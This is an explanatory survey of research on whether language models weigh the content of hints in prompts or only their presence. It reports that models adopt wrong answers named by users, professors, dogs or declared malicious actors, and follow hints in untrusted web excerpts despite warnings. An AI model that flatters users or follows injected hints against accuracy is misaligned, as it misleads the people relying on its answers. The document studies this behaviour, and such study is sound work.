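# Whether language models track the content or merely the presence of hints in their prompts

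## What a model could track in a hint

In research on language models, a hint is text or a pattern in a prompt that points to one answer. Some papers use the term "cue" instead. The sentence "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" is a hint, and so is a series of solved examples in which the right option always carries a black square or always comes first. Language models often switch to the answer that a hint points to, even on questions they answer correctly without one.

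When a model switches its answer to match a person's wrong opinion, the switch looks like a simple case of sycophancy, which means agreeing with someone's view at the expense of accuracy. The model may also be relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but fails when the correlation breaks. The switch alone doesn't establish either diagnosis, because switching can be sensible, as when a student trusts a professor's word over a vague memory. The diagnosis depends on which properties of the hint the model responds to.

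Suppose a model is asked "Which planet has the shortest day?" with the options (A) Earth, (B) Saturn, (C) Mars and (D) Jupiter. The right answer is Jupiter, whose day lasts just under ten hours, slightly less than Saturn's. Without a hint, the model answers Jupiter 60% of the time, Saturn 30%, and Earth and Mars 5% each (these figures are invented for illustration). When the line "A professor thinks the answer is (D)" is added to the prompt, the model answers Jupiter more often. When the hint names (B) instead, it mostly answers Saturn.

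The model could register four facts about that last hint: a hint exists, it names option B, its source is a professor and so presumably reliable on planets, and B is wrong. The first two can be read directly from the prompt. The third is only partly in the prompt, because judging the source's reliability also requires general knowledge about professors. The fourth is not in the prompt at all, and the model can discover it only by working on the question.

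A model that responds only to the first two facts tracks the presence of the hint. It switches to the answer the hint names, whatever the hint's merit. A model tracks content if it responds to what bears on that merit, namely the reliability of the source and the correctness of the answer. A bare "Are you sure?" from the user can also make a model change its answer, but it is not a hint in this sense because it names no answer.

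### The paired-prompt experiment

The standard experiment asks every question at least twice. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) use one prompt with the question alone and, for each option, another that adds a hint towards that option. They credit the design to Turpin and colleagues (2023) and two later studies. The answer to the first prompt is the unhinted answer, the baseline against which the other answers are compared.

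If a model answers Jupiter without a hint but Saturn when a hint names Saturn, the hint has caused a flip. If the model still answers Jupiter, it has resisted the hint. If the hint names Jupiter and the model answers Jupiter again, it has agreed with a hint that it did not need. The unhinted prompt is needed to distinguish this last outcome from a flip, because the model gives the hinted answer in both. A model can also switch to an option that the hint does not name, but Mirtaheri and Belkin found this uncommon.

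Studies differ in which answer they hint at, and this choice limits what they can show. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, hint at wrong options and count flips, which they call caving, among questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, draw the hinted answer at random from the options that the model did not choose, so a hint can be right only where the model was wrong. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, pick the hinted answer without consulting the answer key. An experiment with only wrong hints measures the damage they do, but it cannot show whether the model tracks a hint's content or merely its presence, because there are no right hints for comparison.

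Much of this literature also covers the separate question of whether a model mentions the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out the hint does not by itself prove the reasoning unfaithful.

A flip is a coarse measure and in one respect a misleading one. A finer measure is the log-odds shift, which is the log-odds of the hinted answer with the hint minus its log-odds without it. The log-odds are log(p/(1−p)), where p is the answer's probability and the logarithm is natural. They are zero when p is one half and grow without limit as p approaches one. A shift of s multiplies the odds by e^s, so a shift of 2 makes the odds about 7.4 times as large.

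If a hint applies that shift of 2 to the planet question, and the options it does not name keep their proportions to one another, a hint towards Jupiter raises Jupiter from 60% to 92%. A hint towards Saturn raises Saturn from 30% to 76%, making it the model's most frequent answer. A hint towards Earth raises Earth from 5% to 28%, but Jupiter still leads at about 45%, so the experimenter records that the model resisted the hint. The shift is the same size in all three cases and does not depend on plausibility, but anyone who counted flips would conclude that the model follows plausible hints and rejects silly ones. Counting flips can also miss an influence entirely. For example, a shift of 0.5 towards Saturn raises it from 30% to 41% without changing the most frequent answer.

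Without a hint, a model is usually more likely to give the right answer than a particular wrong one. A model that tracks only the presence of a hint will therefore give the hinted answer more often when the hint is right. For content tracking, selectivity means following right hints more than wrong ones by a larger margin than the unhinted probabilities explain. Measuring it takes many attempts per question. Guo and colleagues had two of their three models answer each question 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each of their main hints.

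### Recording a fact and using it

A model can record a fact about a hint without using it. It records the fact if someone can read it from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer. It uses the fact if changing the record would change the answer. Testing for recording and testing for use require different tools, and some knowledge of the model's internal structure.

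The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) likewise describes heads as moving information between tokens, and the residual stream as mostly gathering features at each token. This matters for hints because the letter "B" is in the middle of the prompt, while the answer forms at the last token, and only attention heads can carry the letter there.

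A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations on many prompts, labels each with the property, such as the option that the hint names, then trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If it beats chance, the property can be read from those activations. Researchers can also run a control task with randomly assigned labels, which, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, exposes a probe that has merely memorised words. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models. That work identified many properties that activations contain, but researchers still disagree about what can be concluded from these findings.

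Activation patching tests whether a model uses a component's output to produce its answer. A researcher can run the planet question without a hint and save the output of one attention head. They then run it again with the hint towards Saturn, but replace that head's output with the saved one. If the answer returns to Jupiter, the head's output in the hinted run was helping to produce the flip. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) scores the result from 0, where the patch changes nothing, to 1, where it completely restores the unhinted answer.

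In one of their questions, the right answer is (D) Helium, but a user's opinion draws the model to (B) Hydrogen. They also use a control prompt that omits the opinion and swaps the two options' labels, so that the model answers (B) and is right. This separates components that help choose answers generally, which matter in both cases, from components that have something to do with the opinion, which matter only when it is present.

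A probe can recover a fact that the model doesn't use, because researchers train the probe to exploit any trace of the fact in the activations, and the model's later layers may ignore that trace. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered grammatical properties such as tense about equally well whether or not the model's task required them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares how heavily a probe relies on each of a set of features inside a language model with how much disturbing each feature would change the model's true-or-false answer. Many of the features the probe relied on were mostly readouts, meaning that the probe could use them but they had little effect on the answer. The same problem can arise with hints, because the hinted letter is part of the input and some trace of it is bound to survive in the activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin could often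 read the letter from the residual stream even when the model's answer did not follow it.

In the opposite case, which is less intuitive, the model uses a signal that a probe barely finds. The clearest demonstration comes from a vision model. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count black shapes on a grid. They then replaced the middle-layer activations of the shape in a one-shape image with those of the same shape in a two-shape image. The model's count went from one to two, although a probe on such tokens recovered the count poorly. In the last layers, the probe's accuracy on these tokens rose above 90%, but replacing their activations no longer had any effect. This is a toy task, and the middle-layer tokens may carry a partial signal that a probe for the exact count undervalues,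 since a probe finds only what it was trained to find.

When a study finds no record of a hint's content in a model, that means only that its method did not find one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, Chen and colleagues could begin to undo the effect of a wrong opinion in the prompt by patching the last token's residual stream at around layer 12. Yet when the residual stream is converted directly into answer letters, all four options stay near chance until layer 16. Trained probes did find the named option in the output of some early attention heads, so the information was present but direct conversion missed it.

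Patching replaces everything that a component carries, so a successful patch does not show which of the four facts was responsible. Elazar and colleagues devised a more targeted test, which uses a probe to find the direction in the activations that encodes a property, removes that direction and measures the change in behaviour. For sycophancy, the most telling result would be that a model gives the hinted answer even though its activations contain a readable record that the answer is wrong.

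### What each kind of model would do

Guo and colleagues supply a benchmark for how much a hint should move a model on questions with four options. They assume a source that is right with probability r and otherwise chooses evenly among the three wrong options. The source names option B with probability r if B is right, and with probability (1−r)/3 if another option is right. When the source names B, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of B by the ratio of these probabilities, so the log-odds shift by log(3r/(1−r)). The shift is about 3.3 for a source that is right 90% of the time and zero for one that is right 25% of the time, which is the accuracy of pure guessing. At 10% it is about −1.1, because a source that is wrong more often than chance gives evidence against the option it names.

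The formula depends on r, not on whether B is right. An ideal reasoner who has only its unhinted probabilities and the source's record would therefore give right and wrong hints from that source the same weight. Equal weighting is not a fault in itself, but it is one if the weight stays the same whatever r is, or if the model could have found out that the hint was wrong but didn't.

The table sets out what three idealised models would do. Each entry describes the log-odds shift of the answer that the hint names.

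| Hint | Tracks presence only | Also weighs the source | Checks the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right hint | Up by a fixed amount | Up, and further for a better source | Up |
| Wrong hint | Up by the same amount | Up as far as for a right hint from that source | Little or no shift if the model's knowledge rules the answer out |
| Source described as unreliable | Up by the same amount | Zero if the source is guessing, down if it does worse than that | Depends on the answer, whatever the source |
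| "The answer is not B" | B goes up, if naming it is all that counts | B goes down, and further for a better source | B goes down only if the model's knowledge also speaks against it |

Real models may mix these responses. The negation row is also the weakest test. A model that understands "not" will move away from B without weighing the source's reliability or checking any facts about planets, so a fall in B rules out little beyond the possibility that the model is simply matching the letter.

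The last column needs more care than the others because no model has the answer key. A model can identify Saturn as the wrong answer only from what it learned about planets in training. Saying that a model tracks correctness can therefore only mean that its knowledge of the question limits the effect of the hint. Where that knowledge is mistaken, a model that checks hints against it will reject right hints and accept wrong ones. A researcher with the answer key will then score the model as too quick to reject hints or too quick to accept them, even though it checked them as it should.

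The model's knowledge has already shaped its unhinted probabilities, which is why the constant push towards Earth failed. Checking a hint means more than this only if the shift itself is smaller for answers that the model has grounds to reject. Those grounds could come from working on the question again after reading the hint, as when a model redoes a calculation. They could also come from recognition, since a right answer is sometimes easier to recognise than to produce, though this helps less in multiple choice, where the model sees all the options from the start. A fair test has to match right and wrong hints on unhinted probability, for example by comparing a right answer that the model gives 30% of the time on one question with a wrong answer that it gives 30% of the time on another. If hinting raises the probability of the right answer more, the model's knowledge is affecting how it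 responds to the hint, beyond its effect on the unhinted answer.

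## How far a hint moves the answer, and whether being right matters

To compare right and wrong hints fairly, we need to know how a hint's effect varies with the unhinted probability of the answer it names. Guo and colleagues propose that a hint multiplies the odds of the hinted answer by some factor, and the other answers lose probability in proportion to what they had. If p_j is the unhinted probability of option j and the hint names option i, the hinted probabilities are proportional to p_i·exp(Δ) for option i and to p_j for every other option. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt, and Δ is the log-odds shift. In the planet question, Jupiter starts out twelve times as likely as Mars, and a hint towards Saturn lowers both probabilities but leaves their ratio unchanged.

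The rule also splits the shift into two parts, Δ = α + η. Here α is the strength of the source, which is the same for every question, and η is the susceptibility of a particular question and hinted answer, which is the same for every source. Guo and colleagues add that η averages about zero at every unhinted probability between 0.1 and 0.9. On average, then, a hint shifts the log-odds of the hinted answer by about the same amount whether the model gives that answer 10% or 90% of the time without the hint. The rule has no term for correctness, but correctness could still matter if η is larger for right answers.

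### How well the rule fits

The experiment used three small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, Guo and colleagues chose 800 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and one option per question to hint at. They picked the options so that the model's probabilities of choosing them without a hint were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1. The hint was one added sentence, "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". Other runs replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". Qwen and Gemma answered each question 500 times per condition and SmolLM3 200 times, always writing a chain of thought first. An option's probability is the share of final answers that chose it.

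The professor's hint shifted the log-odds by 3.86 on average in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's hint shifted them by 2.40 and 2.08, which still multiplies the odds by about 11 and 8.

Guo and colleagues measured the fit with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how badly one distribution predicts another. They used the unhinted distribution as the baseline prediction and calculated how much of its error the tilt removes. With a separate shift for every question and source, the tilt removes 95% to 99%. This overstates the fit, because such a tilt matches the hinted answer's probability by construction and can go wrong only in how it divides the remaining probability. The version with one α per source and one η per question is a stricter test, since it has 802 parameters instead of 2,400, and it still removes 93% to 98%.

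The most convincing evidence is a prediction test. The researchers held out a model's responses to one source on a question, then estimated η from the other two sources and α from other questions. Predictions using only α, the source's average strength, had errors of 0.057 for Qwen, 0.109 for Gemma and 0.076 for SmolLM3. Adding η cut these to 0.015, 0.026 and 0.027. When the dog sways the model on a question, the professor usually does too.

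The claim of a constant average shift holds up reasonably well. When Guo and colleagues fitted the hinted log-odds as a straight line in the unhinted log-odds, the slopes fell between 0.92 and 1.09, where 1 means a constant shift. However, they chose the range from 0.1 to 0.9 after looking at the curves. Above 0.9, the measured shift drops, partly because no answer can be chosen more than 500 times out of 500. The shift is also constant only on average. Across questions, the dog's shift has a standard deviation of 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma, though some of this is sampling noise. The ratios among the other answers also change a little, so odds of 3 to 1 become about 3.5 to 1 in Qwen. It is unknown whether much larger models follow the rule.

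### Why right hints win without a check

Suppose a hint always raises the log-odds of the hinted answer by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4 whether the hint is right or wrong. A right answer with an unhinted probability of 0.80 rises to about 0.97, and a wrong answer at 0.10 rises to about 0.45. The model gives the hinted answer much more often when the hint is right, but that difference alone doesn't show that it can tell right hints from wrong ones.

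Subtracting the unhinted rates doesn't help. The right answer gains 17 percentage points and the wrong one gains 35, so the same model now seems to favour wrong hints.

Counting flips has a different flaw, as the planet question showed. It misses any shift that leaves the most frequent answer unchanged. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) built *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* around this problem. They gave models questions with one right and one false option, and defined the truth margin as log P(right) − log P(false) without any pressure. Their "push" is the amount by which a hint towards the false option reduces that margin. The model flips only if the push exceeds the margin.

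One study applied thirteen kinds of social pressure to 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Eight kinds endorsed the false option, and these flipped between 17% of answers, when a user was "very unsure", and 55%, when an expert argued for it. The other five gave social context without endorsing an option, such as a user claiming to be a professor, and each flipped fewer than 1%. The flips therefore depend on the prompt endorsing an answer. A model that tracked only the presence of a hint would ignore the five controls, but so would one that weighed the hint's content, since the controls endorse no answer for it to weigh.

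Models flipped less often after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On identical items, tuned models flipped 16.3% of the time and their untuned counterparts 23.3%. The median truth margin was 10.75 log-odds units larger after tuning. The hint's push was also larger, by 2.67 units, but tuned models' margins were much more spread out in general. When De Marez and colleagues divided each model's shifts by its own spread, the difference in push disappeared. Tuned models flip less often because they have a larger truth margin before the hint is added, and there is no sign that they discount the hint more.

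This comparison rests on only 87 distinct questions. Under the most damaging kind of pressure, tuning made models more robust in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. A larger margin explains only part of the benefit of size. Between the smallest and largest tuned models of a family, the median margin grew by 7.68 units, but the push also shrank by 1.44. Every endorsement in the study was false, so it remains unclear whether the larger models resist false hints in particular or all hints.

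### When the shift depends on the starting point

If every model followed the constant-shift rule, researchers could avoid the confound by reporting log-odds shifts instead of follow rates. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that this is enough. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models, with arithmetic as the main task, and fitted a more general rule:

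margin after the hint = w × margin before the hint + tilt

The margin is the log of the ratio between the hinted answer's probability and the right answer's. The weight w is how much the model's earlier preference between the two answers still counts, and at w = 0 it no longer counts. In Guo and colleagues' rule, w = 1, as it is for an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who counts earlier beliefs once and in full. In the nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic, w lay between 0.20 and 0.65. It was higher when the hinted number came from a user (0.30 to 0.85) than when it came from a software tool (0.00 to 0.44).

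When the weight is below 1, an unselective model can shift more toward wrong hints than right ones. Take a question with two options, a weight of 0.5 and a tilt of 2. A hint toward the right answer raises its probability from 0.80 to 0.94, a log-odds shift of 1.3. A hint toward a wrong answer raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.71, a shift of 3.1. The wrong hint has more than twice the effect, though again the model hasn't checked whether either hint is right. So log-odds shifts can mislead as badly as raw rates unless the right and wrong answers start from the same probability.

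It isn't clear why the two papers disagree about w. They tested none of the same models. Guo and colleagues counted final answers to four-option questions after a chain of thought, whereas Kawada and Kellis measured the probability of a number at the answer position. Hints also shift open numerical answers less cleanly toward the named answer than they shift lettered ones. The named number received only 31% to 60% of the total tilt, and the rest went to other numbers, including the right one.

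Because of that leak, a wrong hint can even raise a model's accuracy. On problems that a model almost never solved without a hint, a wrong number close to the truth raised the rate of right answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems that a model solved 76.3% of the time, a similar near miss cut the rate to 22.4%. A model's accuracy under wrong hints is therefore a poor guide to how far it follows them.

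### Right and wrong hints from equal starting points

The fair test of selectivity compares how far hints shift the probabilities of right and wrong answers that were equally likely without a hint. No published result seems to report this comparison. Guo and colleagues have the data for it, but they do not separate the shifts for right hinted answers from those for wrong ones.

Their results do limit how large the effect could be. A model that knows anything about the questions is right more often about the answers it favours, so the share of right answers among the hinted ones should rise with the unhinted probability. If right hints shifted the answer substantially more than wrong ones, the average shift should rise too. As the unhinted probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9, the average shift rises by 0.24 to 0.42 in Qwen, depending on the source, falls by 0.31 to 0.37 in Gemma and hardly changes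 in SmolLM3. But an opposite trend could hide an effect of being right. A weight below 1, as in Kawada and Kellis, would produce such a trend, because it makes the shift smaller for answers that start out likely.

Another experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a hint's correctness matters. For a test of warnings, they grouped each model's questions into twenty bands by the probability it gave the hinted answer without the hint. They then drew ten questions from each band, choosing ones with wrong hinted answers where possible. The hinted answer was wrong in all 200 of Gemma's questions and in 188 of Qwen's. The full sets cover the same range of probabilities but include many right hinted answers, 375 out of 800 for Qwen.

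| Hint | Qwen, full set | Qwen, nearly all wrong | Gemma, full set | Gemma, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3.86 | 3.68 | 3.42 | 3.03 |
| Dog | 2.40 | 2.23 | 2.08 | 1.91 |

The shifts are slightly smaller in the sets of wrong answers. For Qwen, the gap would mean that right hints shift the log-odds by about 0.4 more than wrong ones. That figure may overstate the difference, because the wrong-answer sets counted unreadable answers differently and used 200 samples per condition instead of 500, which lowers the largest shift the method can register. Even a difference of 0.4 would be small compared with the total shift of 2 to 4.

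Kawada and Kellis come closest to a deliberate test, although they compare two kinds of wrong answer. For the sum 4 × 28 + 15 = 127, a hint of 137 has the right last digit but a hint of 138 does not, and a model can find the last digit without working out the whole sum. Kawada and Kellis matched such numbers on their distance from the correct answer and on how probable they were without a hint. A model that checks the last digit should adopt numbers like 138 less often.

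Detectable errors in a hint reduced its influence on Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-14B by more than their unhinted probabilities explain, which is a narrow form of content tracking. Two other versions of the test gave the same result. The evidence for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B was inconsistent, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no effect.

A wrong hint can be persuasive when it matches an error the model already tends to make. Gemma 4 31B, which rejects most wrong numbers, adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when given it as a hint, but adopted comparable wrong numbers it had never produced itself only 6% of the time. On most of these problems, the model was already more likely to give its most common wrong answer than the correct one without a hint. A source that makes the same mistakes as the model therefore does more harm than one that errs at random.

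Models can also adopt a hint that they are able to recognise as wrong. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic problems that require assigning true or false to each variable so that a list of conditions holds. In one prompt the model judged a proposed assignment, and in another it solved the problem with that assignment as a hint. Each of the twelve models adopted 93% to 100% of the assignments it had correctly rejected in the first prompt. The rate can be much lower on other tasks. Llama 3.3 70B adopted every rejected assignment, but on word problems it gave the number it was shown only about a third of the time.

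### Right and wrong hints in free-form mathematics

Multiple-choice questions show the model the right answer even without a hint. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, avoided this by using problems without options. They tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 100 problems from each of four collections: AIME (competition mathematics), GSM-Hard (difficult school-level problems), MATH-500 (more advanced mathematics) and UniADILR (logic). To make a wrong hint for the mathematics problems, they multiplied the right answer by a random number between 0.1 and 10 and added a random whole number between −100 and 100. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the hint states an answer plainly and attributes it to a professor.

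| Problems | Model | No hint | Right hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-4o | 17.5 | 47.9 | 18.9 |
| AIME | Gemini | 68.5 | 94.4 | 62.9 |
| GSM-Hard | GPT-4o | 67.7 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| GSM-Hard | Gemini | 68.0 | 89.4 | 44.9 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o | 78.6 | 86.0 | 75.5 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini | 92.5 | 96.7 | 87.7 |
| UniADILR | GPT-4o | 34.4 | 54.1 | 33.0 |
| UniADILR | Gemini | 41.3 | 77.3 | 34.8 |

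With 100 problems per row, differences of a few points mean little. Still, right hints help in every row, and wrong hints mostly do little damage. GPT-4o gains 30 points on AIME from a right hint and loses nothing from a wrong one. A constant shift would produce much the same table, even though the pattern looks like selectivity. With a shift of 4, a right answer that the model gives 5% of the time without a hint rises to 74%, while an arbitrary wrong number that it gives 0.01% of the time rises to about 0.5%. Randomly altered numbers will usually be about that unlikely, so wrong hinted answers usually start with a much lower probability than right ones.

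A wrong hint can also change many answers without changing accuracy. GPT-4o fails more than four in five AIME problems without help, and replacing its own wrong number with the professor's wrong number leaves its accuracy the same. Marioriyad and colleagues do not report how often the models gave the hinted number. The clearest damage is Gemini's 23-point drop on GSM-Hard. An implausible number can evidently disrupt a model that would otherwise have been right. This is easier to explain if hints weaken the model's earlier preferences, as Kawada and Kellis found.

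These results are harder to interpret because Marioriyad and colleagues computed accuracy only over outputs that followed the required format. The models had to put each reasoning step and the final answer between set tags, within 3,000 tokens. On AIME, 73% of Gemini's outputs did so without a hint, 71% with a right hint from the professor, and 35% with a wrong one. Gemini gave a valid right answer to 50 of the 100 problems without a hint, 67 with a right hint, and 22 with a wrong hint. Its reported accuracy drops by only 6 points under wrong hints, while the number of valid right answers falls by more than half. If hard problems were more likely to produce invalid outputs, the reported 62.9% accuracy under wrong hints overstates Gemini's performance.

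The two hints had the same wording and differed only in the number, so the collapse in format must be a reaction to the number. Gemini may have derived a different answer, kept reworking the problem and run out of tokens, or it may have commented on the professor's mistake outside the tags. Either would be a response to content, even without a usable answer. But Gemini may have reacted to the number without deliberately checking the hint. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and an altered number may fall outside that range and look wrong at a glance. A model that solves the problem as usual will also notice when its own result conflicts with the hint. When the hint replaced the number with an unsolved sum, the gap in valid outputs shrank to 73% against 58% for sums with two operators, and disappeared for sums with four.

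### How far an opinion ought to move the answer

Comparing right and wrong hints requires an answer key, and many of the questions people ask models have none. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy without one. Their tasks included predicting how a conversation would end and judging whether an action was moral. They asked the model how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not, and finally how likely the outcome was given the evidence. They could then use Bayes' rule to calculate what the final probability should have been, based on the model's first three answers.

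They repeated the final question with an opinion added, either from a named stranger or from the user ("I believe"). The change in log-odds between these two versions isolates the extra weight the model gives to the user. When they asked for each probability once, the change was 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 in GPT-4o-mini and 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B. These shifts are not directly comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, because they are changes in the percentages a model states rather than in how often it gives an answer.

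The user's opinion generally increased the error when the model had already moved too far in response to the evidence, and generally reduced it when the model had moved too little. Atwell and colleagues count the reduction as luck, since the model got closer to the right figure for a bad reason. Similarly, an improvement in accuracy after a hint does not prove that the model weighed the hint's content.

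However, their Bayesian figure uses only the separate evidence and gives the opinion no weight, so a model that sensibly defers to a well-informed user will score as less rational. The comparison with a stranger avoids this problem only if the user knows no more than the stranger does. Someone asking about their own negotiation may well know more about it than a person identified only by a common first name, in which case giving the user's opinion some extra weight would be reasonable.

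## Whether models weigh what they are told about the source

A prompt can state how reliable a hint's source is. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, the Bayesian benchmark introduced earlier requires a log-odds shift of log(3r/(1−r)).

In the planet question, the model answers Saturn 30% of the time without a hint. A hint for Saturn from a source that is right 95% of the time should multiply Saturn's odds by 57, a log-odds shift of 4.04, and raise its probability to 96%. If the source is right only 5% of the time, the shift should be −1.85, which lowers the probability to about 6%. If the source is right 25% of the time, the hint should not change the probability.

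This benchmark treats how often a model gives an answer across runs as its degree of belief in that answer, which is questionable. A model that always gives the answer it finds most likely can change its answers sharply after a small change in belief, so the exact size of the ideal shift is debatable. The direction is much less debatable, since a source that guesses, or does worse than guessing, should not make a model more likely to choose the option the source names.

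### Declared accuracy

Guo and colleagues tested Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B against this benchmark on 200 questions each. Each prompt included a prediction from a predictor described as independent, its stated accuracy, and a note that when it was wrong, it chose evenly among the wrong options. Only the stated accuracy changed between conditions. The table gives the average log-odds shift for seven of the nine percentages they tried.

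| Declared accuracy | Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | 4.41 | 2.10 |

Both models adjust to the source's reliability much less than Bayes' rule requires. As reliability rises from 5% to 95%, the shift required by Bayes' rule rises by 5.89, while Qwen's shift rises by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. About two thirds of Qwen's shift at 95%, and more than four fifths of Gemma's, is already present when the source is guessing, so that part doesn't depend on reliability. Qwen's shift at 95% is almost exactly what Bayes' rule requires, so an experimenter who tested only good sources might wrongly conclude that Qwen weighs them well.

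The result in the first row is the strangest, because a predictor that is never right rules out the option it names, yet Qwen gave that option in 79% of runs, up from 49% without the hint. Qwen's shift is smaller at 0% than at 1% (2.00 against 2.83), which is weak evidence that this implication sometimes affects its answer. Gemma shows no such drop.

Even models as small as Qwen and Gemma can process a statement that counts against an option. When Guo and colleagues changed the professor's sentence to "the answer is not (X)", the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. If the professor is right, this hint carries the same information as a prediction of X from a predictor that is never right, since both mean that X is wrong. Yet the predictor's hint moves both models towards X.

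The negated hint states the conclusion, whereas the model has to infer it from the percentage. Adding "not" reverses both models' response, so they evidently respond to more than the letter in the hint. But they largely fail to combine a stated reliability with a named option. Larger models may be better at this inference, but Guo and colleagues tested declared accuracy only on these two.

### Dogs, malicious actors and self-confessed ignorance

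Descriptions in words have a larger effect than percentages. Solving the benchmark for r gives the source accuracy that would have justified the average shifts reported in the previous section. For the professor, it is 94% in Qwen and 91% in Gemma, which is generous but plausible. For the dog, it is 79% and 73%, although random guessing on these four-option exam questions would be right only 25% of the time.

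Hints attributed to a friend had nearly the same effect as hints attributed to a dog. A model that estimated reliability would give more weight to the friend's hint, because a friend, unlike a dog, can read the question. Hints attributed to a professor had more effect than those attributed to a dog, which shows some sensitivity to the source, but even the dog's hints had far too much effect.

Guo and colleagues then attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The average shift was 0.44 in both models, compared with more than 2 for the dog. For Gemma, the difference between the dog and the malicious actor is about four times the effect of lowering the declared accuracy from 95% to 5%. The description clearly affects the models' answers. But the shift is still positive, and it should be negative if the actor knows the answer and wants to mislead. One could defend a shift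 of zero, since a clever deceiver might name the right answer and expect the model to reject it, but it is hard to defend a shift towards the hinted option.

Effects varied widely around this average, and the malicious hint backfired on many questions and worked on many others. The questions on which it worked were partly predictable from the effect of a friend's hint, so some of what makes a question vulnerable remains when the source is openly hostile. From 425 questions where the hint named a wrong option, Guo and colleagues selected the 20% on which a friend's hint had moved Qwen most, comparing only options with similar unhinted probabilities. On these questions, the malicious actor's hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a comparable random selection.

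Gupta and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b, an older Google model, prompts in which a user claims to "know nothing about this topic" and to be "almost certainly wrong", then names a wrong option. The model chose that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without a hint and 84% when the user gave the plain opinion "I think the answer is X". The disclaimer therefore removed only 13 of the 70 percentage points that the plain opinion added.

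A prompt can also tell the model how to treat the source. Guo and colleagues put the professor's and the dog's hints inside a web page excerpt, then added a warning that the excerpt was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its suggested answer.

| Hint in the excerpt | Model | Shift without warning | Shift with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Qwen | 3.67 | 1.71 |
| Dog | Qwen | 2.01 | 0.99 |
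| Professor | Gemma | 3.60 | 2.06 |
| Dog | Gemma | 3.18 | 1.63 |

The warning removes roughly half of the shift in each row. Nearly all the hints in this test named wrong options, so ignoring them completely would have barely reduced the models' accuracy. Even when the prompt tells Gemma to disregard a dog's opinion, the hint still multiplies the odds of the option the dog names by about five.

### Ranks of expertise

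If models respond to descriptions of a source, they might rank sources sensibly. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested this on eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used four levels of expertise in each of three fields. In medicine, the levels ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. After each question, they added a line saying which answer the person favoured, and they tried both right and wrong answers.

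They found that higher ranks generally had more influence, both in raising accuracy and in lowering it. The table shows results for three of the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the person endorses the right answer and when they endorse a wrong one.

| Person | DeepSeek-R1 8B: right / wrong | Gemma 2 9B: right / wrong | Olmo 3.1 32B Think: right / wrong |
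|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | −12.7 / −1.9 | −8.3 / +2.4 | +46.6 / −7.4 |
| Third-year student | −4.9 / −3.3 | +1.0 / −0.6 | +53.3 / −11.7 |
| Chief resident | +11.6 / −9.3 | +6.7 / −3.8 | +61.7 / −18.1 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 / −35.6 | +27.3 / −22.5 | +67.9 / −18.5 |

Mammen and colleagues describe DeepSeek's gain when the first-year student endorses the right answer as near zero, but their table shows a loss of 12.7 points. DeepSeek and Gemma are both about 11 points less accurate when the student endorses the right answer than when the student endorses a wrong one. Both models move away from whichever answer the student endorses, as if the student did worse than guessing.

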